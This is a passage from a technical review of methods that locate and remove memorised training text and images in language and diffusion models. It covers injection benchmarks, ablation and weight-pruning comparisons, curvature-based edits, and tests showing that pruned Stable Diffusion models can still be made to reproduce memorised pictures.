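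### Whether the methods keep the same order

Chang and colleagues describe the ranking as consistent, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, then Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients, and Activations last. They report the same order in their deletion benchmark, which ablates the neurons each method identifies and measures what the model forgets. They infer from this agreement that both benchmarks reflect the same ability.

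The top of the ranking is fairly reliable. Each mask method was compared with Integrated Gradients in 24 settings (four models, two injection sizes and three values of $k$), with a strict significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. Slimming was significantly better in all 24 and Hard Concrete in 23. Hard Concrete's one exception was the smallest model with 0.1 per cent injected and 0.1 per cent named.

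The lower half of the ranking, which places Integrated Gradients above Activations, does not hold. Even with the per-layer cut, Activations beat Integrated Gradients on both Pythia models when 0.1 per cent of the columns were injected. With the network-wide cut, it did so in 10 of the 24 settings. Eight of those 10 used the smaller injection, including all three on GPT2-XL. On the largest Pythia model, Activations found 50.2 per cent of the injected neurons and Integrated Gradients found 28.9 per cent. The significance tests compared only the mask methods with Integrated Gradients, so they did not test this part of the ranking.

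It is also unclear which of the two mask methods is better. With the network-wide cut, Hard Concrete did better in 16 settings and Slimming in eight. Hard Concrete was well ahead on GPT2-XL, while Slimming was ahead at every $k$ on the largest Pythia model when 0.1 per cent of the columns were injected. On the smallest GPT-2 model, Zero-Out also beat Hard Concrete when both selected 0.1 per cent. The results support little more than the claim that mask methods usually do best on injected sentences.

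Chang and colleagues suggest that the mask methods do better because they consider many neurons together. The example of two neurons that back each other up shows how this could help, but the experiment does not test this effect separately. Unlike the other methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete also require someone to choose a learning rate, a training length and a penalty strength $\lambda$. Chang and colleagues found both methods sensitive to these settings, and chose them for each model by performance on five development sequences. Someone looking for an ordinary memorised passage doesn't know which weights are correct, so can't tune the settings this way and may get worse results.

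Results from a different task show how much the settings can matter. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe mask learning in general as hard to tune and prone to unstable training. They checked how highly each method ranked a set of neurons in layer 18 of a Llama model, which earlier work had shown to be important for tasks such as addition. Integrated Gradients ranked these neurons well, but two existing mask methods, close relatives of Slimming and Hard Concrete, did no better than chance.

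Arora and colleagues also tested a mask method of their own. It matched or beat Integrated Gradients when a small constant in the training procedure was set to 0.01, but performed at chance when the constant was 0.00000001. Unlike in injection, the neurons compute answers rather than store one sentence, the masks were trained on many examples, and masked neurons took their values from a second input. The result makes it hard to believe that mask methods are better at locating neurons in general, though it does not overturn the 2023 ranking.

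Removal tests have also ranked the methods in other orders. In 2024, Sakarvadia and colleagues ablated the neurons identified by the same five methods in a small model of number sequences that reproduced 34.7 per cent of its altered sequences. Afterwards it reproduced none with Activations, 0.6 per cent with Integrated Gradients, 3.0 per cent with Slimming, 9.1 per cent with Hard Concrete and 29.3 per cent with Zero-Out. Activations also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sequences the most. On the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, Activations cut the share of memorised passages from 89 per cent to 7 per cent, while Slimming cut it only to 58 per cent. High recall for injected columns is therefore a poor guide to which method will remove the most memorised text.

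### What recall leaves out

Recall counts every injected column equally, though some may contribute nothing to reproducing the sentence. If 60 of GPT2-XL's 307 injected columns contributed nothing, a method that found exactly the other 247 would have a recall of 80 per cent. Hard Concrete's 146 correct neurons would be 59 per cent of those 247, provided all 146 contributed.

One remedy would be to weight the columns by what they do. Let $c_i$ be the rise in loss when the experimenter restores column $i$ to its value before injection. Weighted recall would then be

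$$\frac{\sum_{i \in G \cap \hat{G}} c_i}{\sum_{i \in G} c_i}$$

taking only columns whose restoration raises the loss. An idle column would count for nothing, and a column that carried half the sentence would count for half. The experimenter would have to restore columns in groups as well as singly, because columns that back each other up would otherwise look idle.

Precision has the opposite problem, since it counts every neuron outside the injected set as a mistake. About 1,327 of the 1,536 neurons that Hard Concrete selects in GPT2-XL are outside that set. Some may be irrelevant, while others may supply the sentence's grammar or carry the signal from one injected column to the next. Running the same method on the original model with the same sentence would help to tell these apart. The original model had not memorised the sentence, so a neuron selected in both models was probably selected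 for its role in general language processing.

The benchmark also lacks negative examples. Chang and colleagues test each altered model only on the sentence they injected into it, explaining that they have no ground truth for text the model learned in its original training. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a method wrongly selects the injected columns for text they don't store.

### Finding memory or finding altered weights

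This gap leaves open the possibility that a method could score well just by detecting that a column has been changed. Injection makes a column help to store a sentence, but it also makes the column different from its neighbours, which went through only ordinary training. This concern is an inference from the design of the benchmark, and Chang and colleagues do not test it.

A program that subtracted the original model's weights from the altered model's would find every injected column. Its recall would be 100 per cent for any sentence, including one the model had never seen, and it would be useless for locating ordinary memorised data. None of the five methods has access to the original model, but they may detect traces of the same difference.

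Activations is the most exposed, because its score includes the length of the column and no measure of whether the model predicts the sentence. If training adds a change $\delta_i$ at right angles to the original column $v_i$, the new length is

$$\lVert v_i + \delta_i \rVert = \sqrt{\lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2}$$

When the change is as long as the column itself, the column's length grows by 41 per cent. Other things being equal, the neuron's score grows by the same proportion on every text that makes it fire, including text unrelated to the injected sentence. The methods that use the loss are less affected, but an unusually long column may disturb many predictions, and removing it could then raise the loss on unrelated text as well.

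The published numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Storing a sentence in fewer columns probably requires a larger change to each. With the network-wide cut on the largest Pythia model, Activations found 17.4 per cent of the injected neurons when 1 per cent of columns were injected and 50.2 per cent when 0.1 per cent were. In both cases it named five times as many neurons as had been injected. But the memory is also more concentrated when it is held in fewer columns, which would be a legitimate reason for them to be easier to find. And on GPT2-XL, Activations had almost the same recall at both injection sizes.

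A negative control could separate the two explanations. The experimenter would inject two sentences, A and B, into the same copy of the model, using two sets of 307 columns that do not overlap, and confirm that the model recites both. Both sets would then be newly altered, but only one would have been trained on A. When used to locate A, a sound method should select many of A's columns and few of B's. If it selected 307 neurons, including 146 from A's set and 3 from B's, that would be good evidence that it responds to the sentence. If it selected 80 from A's set and 75 from B's, that would show that it mostly detects altered columns, even though its 26 per cent recall for A is far above chance.

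The existing models would allow a version of this test that takes less work. The experimenter could take a passage that the model memorised in its original training and run the method on it before and after an unrelated sentence is injected. The experimenter doesn't need to know where the passage is stored, because the injected changes were never trained on it. The columns chosen for the injection may already have contributed to the passage, so some of them could correctly appear on both lists. If many more of them appear after the injection than before, and the model still recites the passage as well as it did, the extra columns are probably false positives.

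## Measuring what the model forgets when the located parts are removed

Researchers can calculate recall only when they chose which weights would store the passage. For a passage that a model memorised in ordinary training, they use a removal test, in which they switch off the neurons or weights that a method identifies and measure what the model forgets. The choice of measures can change which method looks best.

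### Measures of forgetting

Token accuracy is the share of the passage's tokens that the model still predicts correctly. If the continuation has $T$ tokens, $s_t$ is the correct token at position $t$ and $\hat{s}_t$ is the model's top choice there, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{s}_t = s_t\}$$

Chang and colleagues measured forgetting in 2023 with teacher forcing, so the ablated model still saw the correct earlier tokens when predicting each new one. A model that has completely lost a passage can still guess many of its tokens this way, such as the second half of a split word, so its accuracy stays well above zero. A useful baseline would be the model's accuracy on similar passages that it never memorised.

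A small fall in accuracy can stop a model from reciting a passage exactly. If accuracy on a 48-token continuation falls by 5 points, the model gets two or three tokens wrong.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Chang and colleagues count it in characters, because one token may hold several digits. If the correct token is "6789", then "6780" and "and" each count as one wrong token, but their edit distances are 1 and 4.

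Merullo and colleagues let the model generate freely and count the distance $d$ in tokens. A strict match requires $d = 0$. A loose match requires $1 - d/L \ge 0.75$, where $L$ is the length of the continuation, so it allows 12 edits in 48 tokens or two in eight. If an edited model changes one word of a quotation, the quotation counts as forgotten under the strict measure but not the loose one. A stricter criterion can greatly reduce the number of passages that count as memorised. Chang and colleagues accepted 505 passages as memorised by the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, allowing small errors. When Sakarvadia and colleagues required the next 40 tokens to be exact, only 53 per cent of the same passages qualified.

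The usual measure of general damage is perplexity, $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average loss per token on ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity averages over so many predictions that it can miss damage in a narrow area. Hakimi and colleagues edited OLMo-7B to suppress memorised continuations one at a time, and its accuracy on general tasks changed by less than 0.4 points. They also tested the edited model on other sentences that required the same words as the suppressed text. It got 19 per cent of these predictions wrong, although the original model had got them all right.

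Testing one removal at a time can also miss damage that builds up. When Hakimi and colleagues kept each edit and added the next, perplexity rose by 1.3 from 16.6 after 50 edits. After 100 edits it had risen by 53 on average, and the amount depended heavily on the order of the edits.

Mislabelled images allow a more informative check because their true labels are known. Suppose a network has memorised the label "truck" for a picture of a frog. If it predicts "ship" after the removal, it has lost the memorised label, but the removal may have broken the network. If it predicts "frog", it can still recognise the picture using the general rules it learned from other frogs.

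### Passages in the deletion benchmark

Chang and colleagues ran their deletion benchmark on two Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, and on GPT2-XL. For Pythia, whose training data are public, they gave the model 32 tokens of a training passage and tested the next 48. A passage had to pass four filters:

- Accuracy under teacher forcing was at least 90 per cent.
- In free generation, the continuation was within 20 characters of the original.
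- The continuation contained at least 16 different tokens, which excludes text that merely repeats itself.
- The passage did not share too many word sequences with another passage in the set.

This left 505 passages for each Pythia model. GPT2-XL's training data are not public, so Chang and colleagues searched by hand for text the model could reproduce and found 105 passages. These include quotations from Churchill and Steve Jobs, lines from *Dune* and the Bible, the US presidents in order, software licences and a journalist's email address. The researchers tuned the methods on five passages from each set and tested them on the rest.

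For each target passage, the researchers applied one of the five localisation methods, zeroed the top 0.1 or 0.5 per cent of neurons in every layer except the bottom one, and measured accuracy on the target. They also measured accuracy on the other memorised passages in the set, to assess non-target forgetting, and perplexity on 2,048 random training sequences. They started from the original model for each target.

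### Erasure against selectivity

The table shows how many points of accuracy the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model lost. "Target" is the passage that the method had to locate, and "others" is the average over the other memorised passages.

| Method | Target, 0.1% removed | Others, 0.1% removed | Target, 0.5% removed | Others, 0.5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 3.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
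| Slimming | 24.1 | 4.2 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.9 | 2.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 11.5 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A method can easily do better than a random choice of neurons, because most neurons matter little to any one passage. The columns for other passages give a harder comparison by showing what happens to a passage when the experimenter removes neurons chosen for a different one. With Hard Concrete, removing a passage's own neurons lowered its score by 57.7 points, and removing another passage's neurons lowered it by 14.7. The method's choice therefore does depend on the passage, though many of the neurons it finds also serve others.

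The best method depends on the purpose. Hard Concrete is best for erasing the passage if losing others doesn't matter. At the 0.5 per cent cut, Integrated Gradients looks better for keeping the other passages, because the target lost 6.6 times as much accuracy as they did, compared with 3.9 times for Hard Concrete. But Integrated Gradients also left much more of the target intact.

A fairer comparison holds the amount of erasure roughly constant. Hard Concrete at 0.1 per cent erased nearly as much of the target as Integrated Gradients did at 0.5 per cent (29.2 points against 32.3), and it did slightly less damage to the others (3.8 against 4.9). So on this model, much of Integrated Gradients' apparent selectivity comes from erasing less. On the smaller Pythia model, the same comparison favours Integrated Gradients, which erased 30.3 points from the target and 2.1 from the others, against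 29.0 and 3.7 for Hard Concrete. Two cuts per method are too few to decide between them. Testing many cuts and plotting the points lost by the target against those lost by the others would show which method does less damage for a given amount of erasure.

Perplexity would not have revealed the difference in how much the model forgot of other memorised passages. At the 0.5 per cent cut on the larger Pythia model, perplexity changed by 0.52 with Hard Concrete and 0.37 with Integrated Gradients, while the drops in accuracy on those passages differed by a factor of three. If the 14.7-point drop were spread evenly, each passage would have about seven wrong tokens out of 48, and the model could recite almost none of them exactly.

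Zero-Out was not the best method for erasure or selectivity on either of the two models where Chang and colleagues ran it, even though it scores each neuron by the effect of removing it alone. They point out that the effect of removing one neuron does not reliably predict the effect of removing hundreds together.

They also used removal to test whether a single layer holds a passage. In GPT2-XL, Integrated Gradients selected about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers, and removing them reduced memorisation of the target passage by 25.8 points. Removing the 300 top-scoring neurons from any single layer reduced it less, except in the bottom layer, where removal damaged all the memorised passages. This suggests that the passages are spread over many layers, as wrong labels were in the classification experiments.

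### Related passages forgotten together

The average for non-target forgetting also does not show which passages the model forgets. Chang and colleagues tested this in GPT2-XL by removing the neurons that Hard Concrete found for one passage and measuring the loss on each of the others. Removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's recall of several other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another in the same way.

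One explanation is that the method is imprecise and picks neurons for addresses in general. Another is that the model uses the same neurons for several related passages, in which case no method could remove one of them by zeroing neurons without affecting the others. Chang and colleagues found web pages that quote many poems and books together, so GPT2-XL may have learned some of these texts together.

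Later work suggests that the collateral damage depends at least partly on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studies unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. The experiments used the same data and three removal algorithms throughout and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models with more separate internal representations kept more of the knowledge they were meant to keep for the same amount of forgetting. A localisation method may therefore score worse on one model than on another even if it is equally accurate on both.

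Whether forgetting related passages counts as damage depends on the reason for the removal. Someone deleting a private address would probably not mind if the model also forgot a neighbour's address, but someone removing one copyrighted poem may want the model to keep the Bible. It would help to report the losses on related and unrelated passages separately. Chang and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their set but treated every other passage as a negative example, which they acknowledge is debatable.

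### Whether a successful change reveals the location

A more basic objection is that changing the wrong part of a model can still have the intended effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts rather than passages. They used causal tracing to locate each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly.

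Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies the feed-forward outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one and sees how far the probability recovers:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

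If the probability rises to 0.4, those layers have an effect of about 0.43, and the experimenter concludes that they carry much of the information.

Hase and colleagues then changed each fact with ROME, an editing method that rewrites weights in one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

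ROME may be too powerful for a fair test. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried weaker editing methods and other goals, including erasing the true answer instead of replacing it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. This left more for tracing to explain, yet it never accounted for more than a further 3.2 percentage points.

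Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Suppose layer 15 adds 2 units in favour of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 5 units in favour of "Paris" will change the answer to "Paris" without altering what layer 15 stores.

Wang and Veitch (2025) strengthened the objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They edited attention heads in Alpaca-7B to make its answers more truthful, using the 16 heads whose values best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a simple edit, these heads worked far better than 16 random ones, which looked like good evidence of location. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets often worked as well as the located heads. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and in five cases editing that single head matched training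 across the whole model.

Chang and colleagues replied to Hase and colleagues that an edit guided by gradients can write new information into almost any layer, whereas ablation can only delete a neuron's contribution $h_i v_i$. They argue that ablation can therefore erase a passage only if the method has found the right neurons. Their control supports this, since removing random neurons lowered the target's score by at most 0.2 points on the larger Pythia model.

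Hakimi and colleagues tested both kinds of change on the same neurons. They looked for neurons to change for 634 continuations that OLMo-7B recites, and found a few for each of 585. The results also count the other 49, which stayed unedited. With the located neurons set to zero, the model still reproduced 69 per cent of all 634 continuations when it always picked the most likely next token. When they instead rewrote the neurons' columns to make the correct next word less likely, it reproduced 41 per cent. After the same rewriting at random neurons in the same layers, the model still reproduced over 99 per cent. The location clearly mattered, but the rewriting did more than delete what the neurons stored, so its greater effect is not evidence of better localisation. The zeroing result also shows that a neuron can contribute to a passage without being necessary for it.

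Ablation can stop a model from reciting a passage by removing parts that recitation depends on but that do not store the passage. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads, which the deletion benchmark leaves untouched, suppresses word-for-word recitation in the same three models that Chang and colleagues used. The result also suggests that recitation can be reduced without first locating a particular passage.

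The reply is also weaker for methods that search for weights whose removal stops the recitation. These methods can only switch each weight off, but with billions of weights to choose from, they may find many different combinations that work. Wang and Veitch's control could be adapted to check this by letting the algorithm choose only from a random half of the weights, then only from the other half. If both searches erased the passage equally well, neither result would show where the model stores it.

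*LACUNA* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025, that successful unlearning does not depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods select. It also warns against using one localisation method's output as the ground truth for another, because this measures only whether the two agree.

### Removing neurons or single weights

Zeroing a neuron removes its whole column of weights, including any the model uses for other text. Removing individual weights should be more selective. In 2024, Sakarvadia and colleagues compared the five neuron methods with six weight methods, first on their small TinyMem models and then on Pythia. Each method had to remove all the memorised sequences at once, rather than one passage at a time.

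One of the weight methods, Subnet, gives every weight a score and drops the highest-scoring ones. It then adjusts the scores to make the model's loss on the memorised sequences as high as possible. This can also destroy weights that the model needs for other text, so Sakarvadia and colleagues added a second goal and called the result BalancedSubnet. If $m$ is the mask of zeros and ones over the weights $\theta$, it minimises

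$$w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(m \odot \theta) - (1-w) \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{memorised}}(m \odot \theta)$$

where $w$ sets the importance of keeping ordinary text intact. Suppose that dropping weight A would raise the loss by 1.0 on memorised sequences and 0.8 on ordinary ones, while dropping weight B would raise them by 0.6 and 0. Subnet prefers A. With $w = 0.5$, A changes the balanced objective by −0.1 and B by −0.3, so BalancedSubnet prefers B.

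In the TinyMem arithmetic model with noisy sequences, BalancedSubnet cut the share of memorised sequences from 34.7 to 0.06 per cent and left accuracy on ordinary sequences at 96.1 per cent, compared with 97.0 before. Activations erased slightly more but lowered accuracy to 87.4 per cent. The results for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model were similar:

| Method | Unit removed | Passages still recited exactly (%) | Perplexity |
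|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.3 | 19.5 |
| Slimming | Neurons | 58.0 | 20.1 |
| Hard Concrete | Neurons | 13.7 | 27.0 |
| Activations | Neurons | 7.1 | 25.5 |
| Greedy search | Weights | 1.4 | 34.6 |
| Subnet | Weights | 3.2 | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 6.5 | 22.7 |

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that weight methods remove memorised text better than neuron methods, probably because they act on individual weights rather than whole neurons. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because none of the neuron methods had a term to protect ordinary text. Subnet, a weight method that also lacks this term, had much worse perplexity than BalancedSubnet, which has it. In the TinyMem language model with backdoors, BalancedSubnet was the only one of the 11 methods to remove the memorised sequences. Subnet left 97 per cent of them, and the neuron methods left them all. Training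 a neuron mask both to remove memorised text and to protect ordinary text would show how much acting on individual weights contributes.

The published figures also depend on how Sakarvadia and colleagues chose each method's best run. For Pythia, they added the percentage change in recitation to the percentage change in perplexity and took the lowest total. A 10 per cent rise in perplexity therefore cancels out a 10 per cent fall in recitation, and someone with other priorities would choose other runs. They also tried 72 combinations of settings for BalancedSubnet but only five for Activations and one for the greedy search, which may have favoured BalancedSubnet.

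A method can also remove memorised passages well without locating them precisely. Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed between about 2 and 10 per cent of Pythia's weights, or at least 130 million weights in the larger model, for some 500 passages. Eichin and colleagues brought recitation close to zero in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights by zeroing only about 200,000 of them (0.02 per cent). They could choose suitable weights from information recorded in the first 2,000 training steps. In smaller models, removing a single attention head was enough to suppress recitation.

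A method can score perfectly on both erasure and general performance without identifying where anything was stored. When Sakarvadia and colleagues trained the arithmetic model further on unaltered sequences, it forgot all the noisy ones and its accuracy stayed at 97.0 per cent. This took about 25 seconds, compared with six for BalancedSubnet.

### Removing directions with low curvature

Merullo and colleagues (2025) remove components of each table of weights, rather than neurons or single weights. They divide the table into these components according to curvature, which describes how sharply the loss bends when a weight changes. For a single memorised example, the loss tends to be highly curved in some direction, because a small change to the weights ruins the exact answer. Different examples use different directions, so the curvature averaged over many examples is quite different.

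Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised passage and 0 for 999 other texts, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The average curvature is 0.1 for the first direction and 1 for the second. Directions used for single examples therefore look almost flat across the whole dataset, while directions that many texts share have higher average curvature. The method removes the flat directions and keeps the shared ones.

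Calculating the curvature exactly is impossible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. For a table of weights $W$, they run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and record the inputs $a$ that enter $W$ and the gradients $g$ at its output. They average these into two tables and find the main directions (eigenvectors) of each:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}] = U_A \, \text{diag}(\mu) \, U_A^{\top}, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}] = U_G \, \text{diag}(\lambda) \, U_G^{\top}$$

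Pairing output direction $i$ with input direction $j$ gives one component of $W$, with curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The method ranks the components by curvature and keeps them from the top until they account for a chosen share of the total. If $M$ is 1 for the components it keeps and 0 for the rest, the edited table is

$$W' = U_G \left( (U_G^{\top} W U_A) \odot M \right) U_A^{\top}$$

For example, if $\lambda$ is (4, 1) and $\mu$ is (3, 1), the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60 per cent of the total curvature means keeping only the first component.

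They tested the method on a vision transformer with 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. They edited the feed-forward blocks of the first and last layers, keeping 75 per cent of the curvature. After the edit, the network gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5 per cent of the mislabelled training pictures, down from 81.6 per cent, and the true label for 66.5 per cent, up from 10.5 per cent. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

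The strongest part of this result is that the edited network gave the true label to its mislabelled training pictures nearly as often as to pictures it had never seen. One would expect this if it had mostly lost the wrong labels and kept its general ability. A broken network choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would almost never pick the right one.

For language, Merullo and colleagues used the curvature method to edit OLMo-2 7B and compared it with BalancedSubnet. They collected 1,000 memorised passages from the training data and used half to train BalancedSubnet and choose settings for the curvature method. They tested both methods on the other half and on 512 famous quotations that neither method had used. The model had to supply the last 48 tokens of each passage and the last eight of each quotation. They also tried a simpler edit that requires no data and keeps the directions in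 which a weight table acts most strongly (those with the largest singular values).

| Edit | Passages, strict (%) | Passages, loose (%) | Quotations, strict (%) | Quotations, loose (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 11.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4 | 8.8 | 16.1 | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 30.4 | 22.5 |

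BalancedSubnet also suppressed unseen passages from the same source, but it worked much less well on quotations. The curvature edit suppressed both, with slightly lower perplexity. Curvature may explain only part of this result, since the simpler edit did about as well. The curvature edit had a clearer lead in the 1-billion-weight version of the model, where it left 27.7 per cent of the quotations, compared with 39.6 per cent for the simpler edit and 57.0 per cent for BalancedSubnet. However, BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity in that version.

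Merullo and colleagues count the loss of the quotations as a success because they want to reduce recitation in general. In a test of localisation, where the task is to remove only the training passages, the same loss would be non-target forgetting. The curvature edit would have destroyed 84 per cent of the quotations, and BalancedSubnet 40 per cent. The curvature method finds weights on which memorised text in general depends, but it does not locate any one example.

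Merullo and colleagues calculate curvature without memorised examples, but they needed a list of memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. They tried different sets of layers, checked how much recitation each edit removed, and settled on layers 23 to 25 and 60 per cent of the curvature. They present the method as needing no memorised examples, but acknowledge this dependence and hope that a better understanding of the method will make the list unnecessary.

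The edit also damages abilities in ways that barely affect perplexity. The 7-billion-weight model kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 per cent on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74 to 86 per cent on factual questions without a source, and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78 per cent on the names of company chief executives. In one school problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until the final sum, where it wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220. Merullo and colleagues could not determine whether the model had memorised such sums or calculated them using directions that are rarely used for other text.

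## Checking whether removal erases the content or only blocks one prompt

In the ablation tests on language models, researchers usually gave the model the same opening before and after the removal. A model could fail to continue from that opening and still produce the passage from a different input. Researchers have examined this possibility most closely in image generators. Two methods from 2024 stopped a model from copying training pictures by switching off very few neurons or weights, but researchers later recovered most of the pictures from the edited models.

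The experiments use Stable Diffusion, an open diffusion model that draws pictures from text prompts. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of about 50 steps until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called the text embedding, which guides every step. An ordinary prompt gives a different picture for each sample of starting noise, but a memorised prompt gives much the same picture every time. There is a public list of 500 memorised prompts for version 1.4. The model copies a whole training picture for 112 of them and only part of one, such as an object or the layout, for the rest.

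### The neurons NeMo selects

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched the cross-attention layers, where the text embedding enters the network. Their method, NeMo, looks for neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorised prompt. If $a_i(y)$ is the average size of neuron $i$'s value for prompt $y$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that size over ordinary prompts, the neuron's score is

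$$z_i(y) = \frac{a_i(y) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

NeMo scores each neuron by how many standard deviations its activation is from its mean, so a neuron with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 6 if it reaches 1.1. NeMo switches off every neuron that scores above 5 or below −5. It then lowers the cut-off in small steps, and also switches off the most active neurons, until the model no longer begins the same picture from different noise. It then switches the neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time, and keeps in its final set only those that bring the copying back.

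For prompts that make the model copy a whole picture, a median of four neurons were left on the list, and 28 prompts had only one. Switching these neurons off lowered the median similarity between the model's picture and the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 means identical. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. As a negative control, NeMo also found no neurons for most of 500 ordinary prompts.

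These neurons matter for copying but are unlikely to store the pictures. Two neurons in the first layer, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, accounted for 17 per cent of the prompts that make the model copy a whole picture. Several different podcast covers depend on the second neuron, so it can hardly contain the details of each. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. This fits earlier findings, reviewed in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), that memorised prompts concentrate the model's attention on a few trigger tokens.

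### Weights shared by many prompts

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, looked for single weights in the feed-forward blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They adapted Wanda, a method for pruning language models (setting their less useful weights to zero). For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects neuron $j$ to output $i$, the score is

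$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \, \lVert h_j \rVert$$

where $h_j$ lists the neuron's values over a set of memorised prompts. For each output, they took the 1 per cent of weights with the highest scores, kept those that scored higher than they did for an empty prompt, and set them to zero.

They repeated this with ten sets of ten prompts and found that the selected weights overlapped heavily. To measure the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$, they used intersection over union:

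$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of 100 weights that share 60 have an IoU of 60/140, or 0.43. Two random selections of 1 per cent of the weights would have an IoU of about 0.005. Pruning the weights found from any one set of prompts also reduced copying for the other 490. Chavhan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on a collection in which 100 pictures appeared 50 times each. An extraction test recovered eight of these pictures before pruning and none afterwards. They concluded that memorisation occupies a small common part of the network.

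A random selection is too easy a baseline for this overlap. The factor $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for every prompt, so it favours the same large weights each time. If one weight is five times as large as another, the smaller one needs a neuron five times as active to match the larger one's score. The comparison with an empty prompt doesn't remove this effect, because weights that matter for any description of a picture could pass it. Running the method on sets of ordinary prompts would show how much of the overlap is related to memorisation. If pruning one set of weights suppresses 490 other pictures, that set is not the location of any particular picture.

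### Recovering pictures from the pruned model

All five NeMo researchers later helped test both methods. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues took each pruned model and, without changing its weights, searched for a different text embedding that would make it generate the memorised picture again. The search needs full access to the model and a copy of the training picture, so it can check whether a known picture is still recoverable but can't discover unknown ones.

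They scored the results with SSCD, a network trained to recognise copied pictures. It turns a picture $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$, and the similarity between a generated picture $g$ and a training picture $x$ is

$$s(g,x) = \frac{f(g) \cdot f(x)}{\lVert f(g) \rVert \, \lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

A score above 0.7 counts as a copy. The memorisation rate is the share of training pictures that the model copies at least once in ten attempts, each from different noise:

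$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_{1 \le r \le 10} s(g_{i,r}, x_i) > 0.7\Big\}$$

This is a stricter test of removal than median similarity, because a picture counts as copied even if the model reproduces it in only one of ten images.

On the prompts that copy whole pictures, the unpruned model had a rate of 0.98. NeMo reduced it to 0.20, but it rose to 0.99 when Kowalczuk and colleagues tried other embeddings. Wanda reduced it to 0.00, and other embeddings raised it to 0.72. The results were similar for 32 pictures in Stable Diffusion 2.0, where other embeddings raised the rate from 0.06 to 1.00 after NeMo and from 0.00 to 0.53 after Wanda.

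The pruning still had practical value. When Kowalczuk and colleagues restricted the search to embeddings that come from actual wordings, they recovered none of the pictures, so someone who can only type prompts may never see them. *Unconsciously Forget* (2025) likewise reports that pruning a small part of a model largely removes the risk of generating copyrighted content. That result concerns the model's output and could hold even if the content remains in the weights.

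### Why the search needs a negative control

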